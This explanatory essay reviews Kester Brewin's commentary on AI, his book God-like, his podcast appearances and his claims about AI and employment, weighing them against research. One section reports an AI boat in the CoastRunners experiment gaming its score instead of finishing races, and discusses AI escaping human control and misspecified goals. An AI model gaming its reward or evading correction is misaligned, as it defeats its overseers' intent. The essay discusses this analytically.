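# Kester Brewin's public commentary on artificial intelligence since God-like

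## Who Kester Brewin is and where he has spoken about AI

Kester Brewin is a British writer, speaker and former teacher who works for the Institute for the Future of Work, a London research charity that studies how AI and automation affect jobs. In March 2024 he published *God-like*, a history of the wish to build machines of higher intelligence. Over the next eighteen months he talked about AI on podcasts and at a summer festival, and wrote about it for a newspaper and a magazine. He came to the subject through teaching, theology and labour policy, and his commentary contributes more to public debate than to technical research.

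Brewin taught for 25 years, according to the biography accompanying Homebrewed Christianity's *Process This* (2024), an episode of an American theology podcast. His employer says he has also worked in communications and advocacy in education and the trade unions. Greenbelt, a British festival with Christian roots where he has often spoken, credits him in its speaker profile *Kester Brewin* with five works of non-fiction, pieces for The Guardian, the education weekly TES and the anti-consumerist magazine Adbusters, and presenting work for BBC Radio 4. The Bridport Prize shortlisted his first novel, *Middle Class*, in 2022. One of his earlier books, *Mutiny*, is about pirates and what people might learn from them.

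The Greenbelt festival's archive entry for Brewin's *A 500-year history of AI* (2024) also lists his other sessions there. The first was a 2004 talk on the urban church, "The Complex Christ", followed by "Dirty Theology" in 2006 and "A plea for Christian piracy" in 2009. In 2012 he spoke on the prodigal son, rebellion and the fight for the commons. In 2013 he joined a panel on radical theology, which uses religious ideas and stories without assuming that a supernatural God exists. No sessions are listed between 2013 and 2024, and every session from 2024 on is about AI.

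By then he had moved to the Institute for the Future of Work, founded by the former employment barrister Anna Thomas, the engineer Naomi Climer and the Nobel laureate economist Christopher Pissarides. He was its head of communications in 2024. He signed *Are the robots coming?* (2025), his article for the wealth manager JM Finn, as associate director. The institute's *About us* page gives his full title as Associate Director of Communications and Training Development. Under both titles, his job has been to explain the institute's research, which other people lead, to outsiders.

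### The book

Vaux Publishing released Brewin's *God-like: A 500-Year History of Artificial Intelligence in Myths, Machines, Monsters* as a 214-page paperback on 15 March 2024. Brewin argues that AI is a new technology but the desire for it is very old. The book covers material from a burning at the stake in 1600 to Silicon Valley, including Faustus and Frankenstein. The title refers to "God-like AI", a phrase for AI far more capable than people that the investor Ian Hogarth had made prominent in 2023. Brewin also considers how people can live with such a machine now that they have one. The book's publicity includes an endorsement from ChatGPT and one from Pissarides, who co-founded the institute that employs Brewin and found the book "beautifully written".

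### Interviews around publication

The first interview came out before the book, on Nick Hilton's podcast the Ned Ludd Radio Hour, named after the legendary breaker of weaving machines. In the episode, *A Brief History of (predominantly Artificial) Intelligence*, the book is still forthcoming and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is new. OpenAI first showed Sora in mid-February 2024, so the episode very probably dates from the four weeks before the book's publication. Hilton asked whether there is something "quasi-theological" in how people talk about the possible effects of these technologies. He fairly described the book to listeners as a history of the impulse that led to AI rather than of AI itself.

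On 17 April 2024 Brewin returned to Homebrewed Christianity, where he had been a guest several times, to discuss AI and the future of religion. Its host, the theologian and minister Tripp Fuller, interviews scholars and philosophers for listeners who want to work out their own faith. In the *Homebrewed Christianity Podcast* listing, Fuller says he aims to bring "the wisdom of the academy's ivory tower into your earbuds". In his introduction to Homebrewed Christianity's *Kester Brewin* (2024), he called *God-like* the most compelling work of radical theology he had read. He took from it that a public square run on market lines deprives people of symbols, and that religious thought has kept some wisdom now needed outside religion. He also described the book as ending in a call to community. Fuller calls himself a friend of Brewin, and his warm introduction is the fullest account of the book's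 religious side that any of the hosts put in writing.

Brewin's next interview, a longer one, was on War Machine, a podcast on religion and critical theory hosted by Matt Baker and Preston Price. Erik Davis, who has long written about technology and mysticism and had praised one of Brewin's earlier books, described the hosts as "renegade academic types" when he was their guest for Techgnosis' *Surf(ac)ing Interstices* (2020). Baker and Brewin talked for 68 minutes about *God-like*, which had recently come out. The programme note repeats Fuller's praise almost word for word, so the episode dates from after 17 April, probably that same spring.

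Brewin reached a different audience on *Is crypto currency supporting terrorism?*, an episode of Somewhere on Earth, a weekly, non-religious technology podcast for general listeners. The episode also included a report on cryptocurrency and crime. Brewin and the presenter, Gareth Mitchell, discussed whether people have finally built a machine more intelligent than themselves, and how centuries of myths and monsters have shaped the development of AI. The episode's listing has no date, but the book was Brewin's latest at the time, so the episode also seems to date from the months around the launch.

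*Theology Meets AI*, episode 268 of Tim Whitaker's podcast The New Evangelicals, is undated. Whitaker makes the podcast for people who are tired of how evangelical churches have worked, including some who have left the faith. He and Brewin discussed how AI is changing people's understanding of reality, and how theology might help them use new technologies wisely. Whitaker was also selling tickets for Theology Beer Camp, an event that Homebrewed Christianity promoted in the notes to its April and July 2024 episodes, so his episode with Brewin most likely dates from 2024.

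### The Homebrewed Christianity series

On 17 June 2024, Fuller and Brewin began an interview series called *Process This: Artificial Intelligence*. Their first conversation covered the technological, ethical, spiritual, political and economic questions that AI raises. They discussed how societies changed their minds about slavery, how AI might affect the workforce, and how films, books and myths shape people's view of technology. Fuller invited listeners to suggest further topics.

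Brewin was the series' first guest and also its co-host. In the notes to Homebrewed Christianity's *Tim Clement-Jones* (2024), Fuller calls him "my series co-host", and the wording suggests that Brewin led that interview himself. The episode with the philosopher John Caputo also describes him as co-host and says he wrote *God-like*. The newsletter page Process This' *Artificial Intelligence* includes Brewin in the bylines of some later episodes but not others.

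| Date (2024) | Guest | Subject | Brewin's credited part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | None | Opening conversation | Speaker, with Fuller |
| 10 July | Tim Clement-Jones, Liberal Democrat peer | Why and how to regulate AI | Co-host |
| July or August | Anne Foerst, computer scientist and theologian | AI with a body, and what counts as a person | No separate credit |
| July or August | John Caputo, philosopher | Technology and theology, with Heidegger and Derrida | Co-host |
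| 19 August | Robert Wright, writer | Evolution, empathy and the future of humanity | No credit |
| 4 September | Christopher Pissarides, economist | AI and change in the labour market | No credit |
| 15 September | Brent Waters, Christian ethicist | Ethical AI and a "return to humanity" | No credit |
| 26 September | Ilia Delio, theologian | AI in the light of Teilhard de Chardin | No credit |
| 27 September | None | Livestream for members | Speaker, with Fuller |
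| 11 October | Rachel Adams, researcher on AI and society | AI in relation to humanity | Named in the byline |
| 12 October | None | Closing conversation, 77 minutes | Speaker, with Fuller |

Brewin may have taken part in the recording even though he has no byline, and he probably helped book Pissarides. Clement-Jones chaired the House of Lords select committee on AI and has written a book in favour of regulating it, while Foerst took part in early work at MIT on AI systems with physical bodies. Interviewing them is evidence of what interested Brewin, but a guest's opinions can't be assumed to be his.

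The guest list shows how broadly he and Fuller viewed the subject. About half the guests are theologians and philosophers, and the others include a legislator and a labour economist. None of the published titles mentions the risk of AI systems escaping human control, a large part of the wider argument about AI in 2024, though the topic may well have come up in conversation.

### Greenbelt and JM Finn

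Brewin appeared twice at Greenbelt over the August bank holiday weekend in 2024. He gave a talk on the 500-year history of AI in a venue called the Pagoda, as a joint session with the William Temple Foundation, a British body that works on religion and public life. The organisers listed it under wellbeing, theology, community, and science and belief. He also spoke on *AI and Earthly Futures*, a panel meant to draw together the weekend's discussions of AI. Chris Baker of the foundation chaired it, and the other speakers were Beth Singler, a professor of digital religion, and Maggi Savin-Baden, an Oxford professor who works on learning. The panel's question was "What is the narrative of our destiny and who do we think controls it?" The wording implies that AI is partly a matter of the stories people tell, which is Brewin's starting point in *God-like*.

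He returned in August 2025 for Greenbelt's *This is Not Another AI Panel*, with Alice Wroe, James Stewart and Hannah Silva. The theme was what to do for people when so much money is being spent on machines.

The JM Finn article followed on 12 September 2025. It is about 1,200 words long and covers how AI is affecting employment and how firms should introduce it. Its first readers were clients of JM Finn, a wealth management firm.

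### Reading the record

That article is Brewin's own written account of his views on AI and work. The Guardian had already published a piece by him in April 2024 about why he wrote an AI transparency statement for *God-like*, telling readers about the use of AI in the book, and why he thinks other authors should do the same. Apart from the book and these two pieces, nearly everything is recorded speech, accompanied by notes from hosts and organisers. These notes reliably give the date, speakers and subject, but they are poor evidence of what Brewin thinks. For example, it is certain that Brewin and Fuller discussed slavery in June 2024, but we can't tell from a programme note whether Brewin drew a parallel with AI, or what it was.

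The notes are also less independent of one another than they look. The newsletter version of the April interview, Homebrewed Christianity's *Kester Brewin*, includes the line that AI is "both stunningly new and rooted in ancient desires". Greenbelt used the same line for his August talk, and it is close to the bookseller's summary of *God-like*, which the Somewhere on Earth listing also follows. When several hosts seem to agree on what Brewin thinks, they may only be repeating the same publicity. One verb does differ, as the newsletter has people learning from old myths how to "survive" alongside AI, while the bookseller has "live" and the festival has "thrive". This change is too slight to show that Brewin became more optimistic, since anyone might have edited those few lines.

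The apparent shift in Brewin's commentary from theology to jobs is partly due to a change in audience. Most of his 2024 appearances were before people with an interest in religion, and the 2025 article was for investors. The workforce was already on the agenda in June 2024, and Pissarides was a guest that September, a year before the article.

Brewin signed the JM Finn article with his job title, built much of it on the institute's findings and wrote of "our research". Its claims can safely be attributed to him, since his name is on it, but it is harder to know which of them he would put differently if he were writing only for himself. The article is the latest dated item in the record, so none of this commentary responds to the events of 2026.

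## AI as an old wish for god-like power

In *God-like*, Brewin argues that the desire for AI is very old. He also holds that older stories about god-like power can teach people how to live with the technology. There is good historical evidence for the first claim, but the second is more doubtful, because people can want or fear a machine for centuries without knowing anything about how it would behave.

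In the book's conclusion, Brewin describes one form of this desire. He notes that in Genesis God makes people on the sixth day and the next is a day off, and infers that "we were born to laziness". He sees the history of technology as a series of attempts "to be relieved of work" and return to that ease. Most of his examples are comic. They include the electric pepper mill and the webcam, which computer scientists invented to avoid walking downstairs to check the coffee pot. He calls the television remote control "a long-form sacrament of immobility". The passage ends with a version of Jesus's promise of rest to the "heavy laden", which reads like an advertisement for machines after the list of gadgets.

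This is a wish for rest, for a machine that takes the work away. The book's title, though, suggests a different wish, for power, which calls for a machine that lets people do more. Brewin's history includes both wishes.

### Why the stories might matter

The best case for Brewin's approach is that stories affect what engineers try to build as well as what the public fears. In September 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, set out to found a church called the Way of the Future. Barbour, in *Technology will never be a god*, quotes its aim to "develop and promote the realisation of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski wanted people to start worshipping this god before anyone had built it. One eccentric founder doesn't represent an industry, but Levandowski built AI systems himself, and he described his goal in religious terms without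 prompting from critics.

An essay in The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, extends the point to AI enthusiasts. Their hope of escaping the body and their fervour for godlike entities belong to what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology", though they present their products as wholly new. The essay traces the Silicon Valley version of this religion to Californian counter-culture, including the *Whole Earth Catalogue* and the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre.

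Stories can also help explain a technical problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has often used the myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat, to explain the danger of giving a powerful AI system a badly chosen goal. The myth is useful here because it has the same structure as the problem.

Pamela McCorduck had traced AI to "an ancient wish to forge the gods" before Brewin made a similar argument. The podcaster Fridman interviewed her about her 1979 book *Machines Who Think* in *Pamela McCorduck*. *‘Artificial intelligence’ myths have existed for centuries* (Falk, 2025) goes back to the ancient Greeks. The historian Ada Palmer covers some of the same ground in Fix The News' *The Long History of AI* and considers what four centuries of argument about souls, slaves and robots can teach people now. Given this agreement, the historical half of Brewin's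 thesis is hardly controversial.

It is harder to say whether the old stories give usable advice. The programmer Willison (2024) published a remark on his blog that *Frankenstein* drew on public worry about electricity and captured fears about being human, but didn't help anyone make better policy for electricity. It also raises the worry that many critics of AI are doing the same thing. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a novel to settle how to regulate a technology, but it is weaker against the Midas example, where the story only helps people see a problem that engineers then have to solve.

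### Bruno, Bush and Engelbart

The publisher's summary introduces the book through three episodes, set in 1600, 1945 and 1968. The 1968 episode is broadly accurate, but the other two are not quite what happened.

In the publisher's version of the first, the authorities burn a monk because he says he has made "a device that will allow him to know all things". The monk is Giordano Bruno, a Dominican friar and philosopher who died in Rome on 17 February 1600. Bruno did design memory devices, which were sets of concentric wheels with letters and images around the rims. A student learned the wheels and then turned them in the imagination to combine and recall ideas. Bruno adapted the method from Ramon Llull, a medieval philosopher from Majorca. In *The Art of Memory* (1966), the historian Frances Yates argued that Bruno hoped to hold the whole universe in his mind this way, so "know all things"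 is a reasonable description of his ambition.

The Inquisition tried Bruno for heresy. The surviving papers deal with his opinions on the Trinity, the divinity of Christ and the Mass, his belief in many worlds, and accusations of magic. The memory wheels are connected to the case through Giovanni Mocenigo, a Venetian nobleman who had invited Bruno to teach him the art of memory and reported him to the Inquisition in 1592 after the two fell out. Most of the Roman trial record has disappeared, which leaves some doubt about the exact grounds for the sentence, but there is no good evidence that Bruno was executed for claiming to have built a knowledge machine. His case supports the idea that the wish is old, but not that the authorities already feared the machine.

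In the second episode, America's leading scientist watches Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, and then outlines a memory machine "that will help end war on earth". The scientist is Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. The episode has the order of events wrong, because Bush had finished *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), the essay that describes his machine, before the test on 16 July. It appeared in the July 1945 issue of *The Atlantic Monthly*, and in it he wrote "as peace approaches", while the war was still going on. *Life* magazine printed a condensed version that September, after Hiroshima, with an introduction that credited Bush with directing work on the bomb. This may be why the essay came to look like a response to the bomb.

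Bush's main worry was that scientists could no longer find what they needed in a "growing mountain of research". He pointed out that Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics had been lost for a generation because his paper never reached the few people able to use it. Bush proposed the memex, a desk that would store a researcher's library on microfilm. He assumed that photographers would learn to shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction, so that a million volumes would fit in one end of the desk. The important part was the indexing, which, as the computer scientist Martin Rudorfer explains in Live Science, would let a user link any two documents and later jump from one to the other with a keystroke, building up trails of related material. Bush closes the essay with the hope that people will grow wiser from their shared record before they destroy themselves in conflict, but saying that the memex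 was meant to help end war overstates this somewhat.

The ex-soldier in the third episode is Douglas Engelbart, who had been a radar technician in the US Navy. He read Bush's essay in the Philippines in 1945. On 9 December 1968, he gave a 90-minute demonstration of his own system at a computer conference in San Francisco. He used a mouse, followed links between documents and edited a text on screen with colleagues at his laboratory some 30 miles away. Stewart Brand, who had just started the *Whole Earth Catalogue*, helped to film it. The publisher's picture of Engelbart as "Zeus-like, dealing lightning with both hands" reflects how the demonstration struck its admirers. Engelbart's own language was much drier. In a 1962 report he defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs and find solutions.

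Bush and Engelbart wanted augmentation, meaning machines that extend what people can do, rather than a mind that would replace human thinking. Bush expected a machine that could draw logical conclusions from premises, but he distinguished repetitive thought, which he was happy to hand over, from creative thought. *Life* was less careful and told its readers that man-made machines would "start to think". This is some evidence for Brewin's view of stories, since a popular magazine had presented a filing system as a thinking machine within two months.

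It also makes the phrase "god-like" ambiguous, because either the machine or its user could have the powers of a god. McCorduck's wish to forge the gods is about the machine. Bruno, Bush and Engelbart wanted greater powers for people. Faustus wants such powers for himself, and that desire ruins him when he sells his soul for knowledge. Frankenstein is ruined by a separate being that he makes and loses control of, which has wants of its own. Of the main figures' stories in the publisher's summary, only Frankenstein's closely resembles the present worry about AI systems that act against their makers.

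Brewin prefers augmentation. In his 2025 article for JM Finn, he wrote that what the new technologies are "best placed to do is enhance our human capabilities". This view is close to Engelbart's, but it fits less obviously with the book's conclusion that people mostly want machines so that they can stop making an effort. If Brewin is right about laziness, firms and users will tend to choose machines that do the work for them, and augmentation will need deliberate support.

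### The theological reading

Several podcast hosts treated *God-like* as a book about religion as much as technology. Tripp Fuller, a friend of Brewin's, went furthest, and the publisher added his praise of the book as radical theology to the e-book's description. In his introduction for Homebrewed Christianity, Fuller also found in the book a need for "the return of theology beyond religion", and described its closing call to community as one "without an addiction to nostalgia or an allergy to the sacred". This is one friend's reading, and Brewin might not describe his book that way.

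The reading still makes sense. For a radical theologian, people who call a machine god-like reveal what they hope to receive from it, such as rest, complete knowledge or rescue from death. The theologian's job is to ask whether it is wise to want these things from a machine, and who gains power when people do. In his passage on the Sabbath, for example, Brewin applies a promise that Christians associate with Jesus to household appliances, and the reader notices how much people already expect of technology.

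The religious comparison can make a prediction look foolish without answering it. The essay in The Immanent Frame calls the Singularity, a supposed point at which AI far surpasses people, an apocalyptic fantasy about a "messianic robot God". Some believers do talk like that, but the idea also rests on an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, which could do the same again. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and extinction, traces this argument from Good to Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 warned of the "physical extinction of the human race" if the Singularity could be neither prevented nor confined. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the same kind of machine and is far more hopeful. To decide between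 them, one has to examine whether the steps of the argument hold, which its resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't show.

### What Hogarth meant by "God-like AI"

The publisher's summary of *God-like* says the UK government's own lead on AI "hailed" the technology as "god-like". The phrase comes from Ian Hogarth's essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, but he used it in a warning. In an extract published by Longreads, he wrote that God-like AI "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He urged companies to slow the race towards AI that can match people in every area, to cooperate, to accept some government oversight and to spend more on alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote as an investor in AI start-ups and did not take charge of the British government's AI taskforce until that June.

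Hogarth saw "two paths to disaster", one already harming particular groups of people and another that could quickly affect all life on Earth. He illustrated the second with an example from Russell's 2021 Reith lecture. The United Nations asks a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic, and carefully specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system finds a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The disaster happens because people left something out of the instructions, not because the machine was proud or malicious.

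The publisher's summary also applies "God-like" to the AI that people have now, whereas Hogarth used it for a future system. In his endorsement, Pissarides similarly refers to the desire to build machines of higher intelligence and adds "now that we have done". The book seems more cautious. Tad DeLay, a writer who is generally sceptical of AI hype, praised Brewin in a Goodreads review for a measured approach to what the technology can and can't do.

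### Can a history of wishes show whether AI is dangerous?

The main problem with using the old-desire thesis to judge AI is that an ancient wish may or may not be achievable. For centuries people wanted to fly and to turn lead into gold. Engineers eventually built aircraft, but alchemists never made gold. Bush gave a good account of how the difference depends on the cost and reliability of parts. Leibniz's calculating machine had most of the essential features of a 1940s keyboard model, but it took more labour to build than it saved. Babbage had a sound idea and generous funding, but still could not produce his great machine. Even a pharaoh with complete plans for a car, in Bush's example, would have strained his kingdom to build one, and it would have broken down on the way to Giza. The desire for calculating machines had hardly changed since Leibniz, but by 1945 factories could make intricate,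 reliable radio valves for thirty cents each, and Bush concluded that "something is bound to come of it".

The same history fits opposite views of AI today. Falk opens his account of centuries of AI myths by suggesting that the current excitement has become a financial bubble, while Hogarth used religious language to warn that the machines might succeed too well.

Brewin has no known published statement on whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The JM Finn article mentions neither, unsurprisingly for a piece for investors about the workplace. He may have given a view on one of the podcasts or in the book's last chapter. According to a Goodreads reviewer, this chapter takes up about a quarter of the book and uses the image of a helmsman to set out Brewin's fears and hopes for AI and how people can govern it. The image comes from cybernetics, the study of control and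 feedback, which is named after the Greek word for a steersman. It suits questions about where society should go and who should decide. It fits worries about loss of control less well, because a helmsman's ship responds to the rudder, and people with those worries doubt that very capable AI will respond to human direction.

Part of that doubt rests on experiments. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to win races, but they trained it on the game's score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It caught fire and crashed into other boats but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

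Loss of control requires that AI systems act against their makers' wishes and that people be unable to stop or correct them. The boat is a small, harmless case of the first. The researchers could switch it off at any time, so it is not evidence of the second, much less evidence that AI will cause extinction. It does show a limit to what some of the old stories can teach. The story of Midas is a better guide to this case than that of Frankenstein, whose creature wants a companion and then revenge. Someone who expected AI to go wrong in that way might not have thought to check how a game awards its points.

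## Jobs, human agency and what society should do

Brewin has written much more about AI at work than about AI that escapes human control. His main statement is *Are the robots coming?*, a September 2025 article for JM Finn. He thinks nobody can yet see a clear effect of AI on job numbers, and that employers get better results from it when they involve their workers. The first claim was reasonable in 2025, although studies from 2026 point to a problem for young people. The second has some support, but less than Brewin suggests.

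### What Brewin claims about jobs

Brewin writes that AI's effect on job numbers is "currently difficult to parse" because so many other things were affecting employment. Technology companies were still correcting for their pandemic hiring spree, several governments had slowed public-sector recruitment, and tariffs were disrupting trade. Britain also had changes in fiscal policy and a shortage of venture capital. Brewin quotes the MIT economist David Autor, who thought it premature to blame AI for recent trouble in the labour market, except in some occupations, such as programming.

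Brewin is more worried that employers will believe the hype and make large decisions about AI without checking its risks and benefits. He cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, who have warned that firms that rush to automate work often don't get the productivity gains they expected. If they are right, people can lose their jobs to AI that can't do those jobs, because a manager believes it can.

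He says less about the future. He expects AI to significantly affect many sectors, but gives no date or number. He also quotes the economist Carl Frey, who saw little sign of mass job losses so far but warned that the big centres of service work "risk underestimating the disruption of AI".

The article's closing paragraph makes its strongest claim, that current research does not support a future in which AI replaces human labour wholesale, and that such a future would not be healthy for society. The claim about research is weaker than it sounds, because employment figures can show that AI has not yet replaced most workers, but not whether it will. To judge that, one needs to know what AI systems are becoming able to do, what they cost and how fast firms adopt them, and the article covers none of this.

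The second half is a moral judgement, which could be right even if machines became able to do every job. Brewin supports it with his institute's finding that good jobs in a region improve health, resilience and community life. But the finding comes from a society where most adults need a job to have an income, so it can't show how people would live if they had the income without the job. In *God-like* Brewin joked that the whole history of technology is an attempt to get out of work, and the article doesn't explain why succeeding in that attempt would be unhealthy.

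### The firm survey

Brewin relies mainly on a study he helped produce, the Pissarides Review. His employer, the Institute for the Future of Work, ran the three-year study of technology, work and wellbeing in the UK with Imperial College London and Warwick Business School. The final report, *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025), lists him in the review team and credits him and three others with its main policy chapter.

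The survey of 1,000 firms matters most to his argument. In *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2023) surveyed senior executives at 1,012 firms with at least 20 employees. In the previous three years, 864 of the firms had introduced AI, robots or other automated equipment or software. Of these, 674 said the technology had created new positions and 478 said it had eliminated some, so many firms had done both. The executives also rated the overall effect on positions from 1 ("a lot less") to 5 ("a lot more"). The average was 3.53, about halfway between no change and "a few more".

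Brewin writes that where firms have "high engagement HR philosophies", adopting these technologies "led to more good quality jobs". Hayton and colleagues call this approach "high-involvement" management, which treats the workforce as a long-term investment rather than a cost to keep down. Such firms spend on training, consult employees about new technology before buying it, and let them use their own judgement at work. The researchers measured this by asking executives how far they agreed with statements about their firm, for example that employees can influence the final decision on a new technology.

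Firms with higher management scores reported better results, but the link is modest. The score has a correlation of 0.22 with the effect on positions and 0.19 with the effect on job quality, so management style alone accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the first and 4 per cent in the second.

"Led to" is also too strong. The survey covered each firm only once, and Hayton and colleagues warn that any causal reading of it is "speculative". A firm that is doing well can afford to train its staff, consult them and hire more people. The same executive also described both the firm's management and its results, so a cheerful executive would tend to rate both highly. Nobody asked workers in this survey whether their jobs had improved. To find out whether consultation itself helps, researchers would need to follow firms over several years, or get some to introduce it before others and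 compare the two groups.

Even a causal result would not show what happens to total employment, because a firm that automates well may grow by taking customers from its rivals. In a 2020 study of French manufacturing, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that firms that bought robots took on more workers, but their competitors shrank so much that employment across the industry fell. A survey in which each firm reports only on itself will miss these losses.

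### Case studies and job advertisements

The results of the case studies were more mixed than Brewin's summary suggests. He counts twelve studies, while the final report gives the number as eleven. For these studies, Hong Yu Liu of Warwick Business School spent hundreds of hours interviewing people who used the new tools. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Firm-level adoption of AI and automation technologies* (2024), workers rarely lost their jobs, but the promised productivity gains did not reliably occur.

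For Brewin, the best case is a maker of vehicle safety equipment that bought a welding robot. Its managers asked the welders for advice throughout, and the welders helped program the machine. The robot worked better as a result, and the welders had more control over their shifts and more interesting work. At an NHS hospital, a surgical robot spared surgeons the injuries that come with years of keyhole surgery, but the scrub nurses lost the more interesting parts of their job and struggled to find the time and money to retrain. A chain of charity shops cut its costs with software that planned delivery routes, but its van drivers could no longer use their knowledge of local traffic, and they felt watched.

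The technology reduced these people's agency without any of them having to lose a job. The Institute for the Future of Work's final report concludes that automation can often make work more routine and more intense, and leave people with less discretion. Brewin left this out of the JM Finn article, where it would have helped readers understand why the way a firm introduces AI matters so much.

The third body of evidence is about skills. The "tens of millions" of advertisements that Brewin mentions are probably the 65 million postings from 2016 to 2022 analysed in *Patterns of co-occurrent skills in UK job adverts* (Liu, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). That paper found that employers increasingly ask for different kinds of skills in the same advertisement. *Old skills, new skills* (Costa, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study for the review, compared about 2.9 million advertisements from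 September 2016 and September 2022. Communication was the most requested skill in both years, while technical skills came and went quickly. Brewin says demand for creative thinking and other human skills "remained constant", which slightly understates his case, since that study lists creativity and critical thinking among the skills that employers mentioned at least three times as often in 2022 as in 2016.

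Advertisements can't settle the argument about displacement, because an employer may be creating a post or just replacing someone who has left.

A bigger difficulty is that the survey and the advertisements describe the labour market before most firms had tried a system like ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Hayton and colleagues finished their survey within a few weeks of that. Costa and colleagues warn that their data are unsuitable for studying the effect of such systems. Some of the case studies do include them, but the survey and the advertisements provide very little evidence about the "AI Agents" whose advertising Brewin complains about in 2025.

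The survey is not a good guide to how many people use AI, either. About 79 per cent of the firms had automated some mental work, but that figure includes ordinary automation, and the researchers deliberately included many large firms. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that only 20 per cent of British workers were using software with AI in it in 2024.

### What later studies found

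Three studies from the second half of 2026 give a better test of the displacement claim. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19 per cent of those jobs have gone, since some young people may have found other work. The title is consistent with Brewin's view that there has been no wholesale replacement. But at least for people starting their careers, the gap counts against his view that the effect on jobs is still too unclear to judge.

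He could have known about an earlier version of this result, which the same three economists had published as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025, about two weeks before his article. Using American payroll records, they found a 13 per cent relative fall for the same age group. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a funding shortage or a tariff that hurt all of an employer's staff would not explain the gap. This answers part of Brewin's objection that too many other things were going on. His article cites Brynjolfsson only for the warning about hurried adoption.

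In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A drop in hiring may barely affect headcount. If a firm of 200 people hires seven graduates in a year instead of the usual ten, its graduate hiring falls by 30 per cent, but its headcount is only 1.5 per cent lower than it would have been. This supports Brewin on wholesale replacement, but it also shows why total job numbers are a poor measure of early harm.

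Statistics Canada's findings are the most favourable to him. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect if a weak economy were causing much of the decline. This supports his point about other causes, though AI could still have worsened the decline in some occupations.

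The three studies suggest that Brewin was right about the labour market as a whole but too relaxed about new entrants. This matters because he puts "those who are in education" at the centre of the problem. All three measure what has already happened, so none can confirm or refute a forecast about more capable AI.

### Workers and regions

Brewin's first remedy is to involve workers in how AI systems are "designed, developed and deployed". He wants human resources departments to help make these decisions, not just the chief technology officer. The welding robot shows why this can help. The people who do a job know things about it that a manager or software supplier doesn't, and they are more likely to use a tool well if they helped set it up.

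It is harder to see how workers would help design the systems. Most firms buy AI from a few large suppliers, and an accounts clerk in Leeds has no say in how a company in California trains its models. Brewin and his three co-authors acknowledge in the review's policy chapter that people often don't control the systems they depend on. In practice, this remedy mostly applies to deployment, meaning which tasks the firm gives to the machine and how much discretion the worker keeps.

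Consultation also works best when the employer and the workers want roughly the same thing. If replacing a team would save a firm a lot of money, the team can lose even if it explains its objections very well. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), Brewin's co-author Abigail Gilbert argued that AI tends to help people who already have good pay and autonomy, while employers use it to push other staff to work faster. She called for regulation. Brewin doesn't call for new laws in the JM Finn article, perhaps because he wrote it for investors.

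His second remedy is to spread investment across the country. The review found plenty of innovation in Oxford, Cambridge and the South East of England, but too little of it reached other places, including some that were ready to use it. In the firm survey, Hayton and colleagues scored each region on education and digital connections. Executives who viewed the technology favourably reported more net job creation only in regions with high scores, and in regions with low scores a favourable view was associated with worse job quality. These are correlations too, but they suggest that good management may not be enough in a place without colleges or decent broadband. Better colleges and broadband would be useful even if AI mattered less than people expect, so this is the safest of his proposals.

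Brewin kept to these themes after the JM Finn article in a newsletter he signed, the Institute for the Future of Work's *March Mid-Month Spotlight* (2026). It promotes new research on how AI changes people's tasks, discretion and accountability. The institute's *April Newsletter* (2026), which came from the wider team, concludes from case studies of eight organisations that those which treat AI as a change in people's work are "far more likely to succeed". Eight case studies are too few to support a claim about likelihood, though they can suggest why a project worked or failed.

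### Teaching capability

Brewin's third remedy is that schools and employers should build general capability rather than teach particular technical skills, among which he includes "AI literacy". In *From skills to capabilities* (Brewin, 2025), an article for careers advisers, he argues that a course in HTML, the language used to write web pages, could be a mistake because demand for such skills changes so fast. The job advertisements support him to some extent, since HTML5 is one of the skills that employers mentioned much less often in 2022 than in 2016.

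Brewin draws on the Capabilities Approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. The approach is a way of judging policies by what people are actually able to do and be. Giving people equal resources is not enough, because they differ in how far they can turn those resources into something they value. Brewin applies this to training, noting that two people can take the same course and get different amounts out of it.

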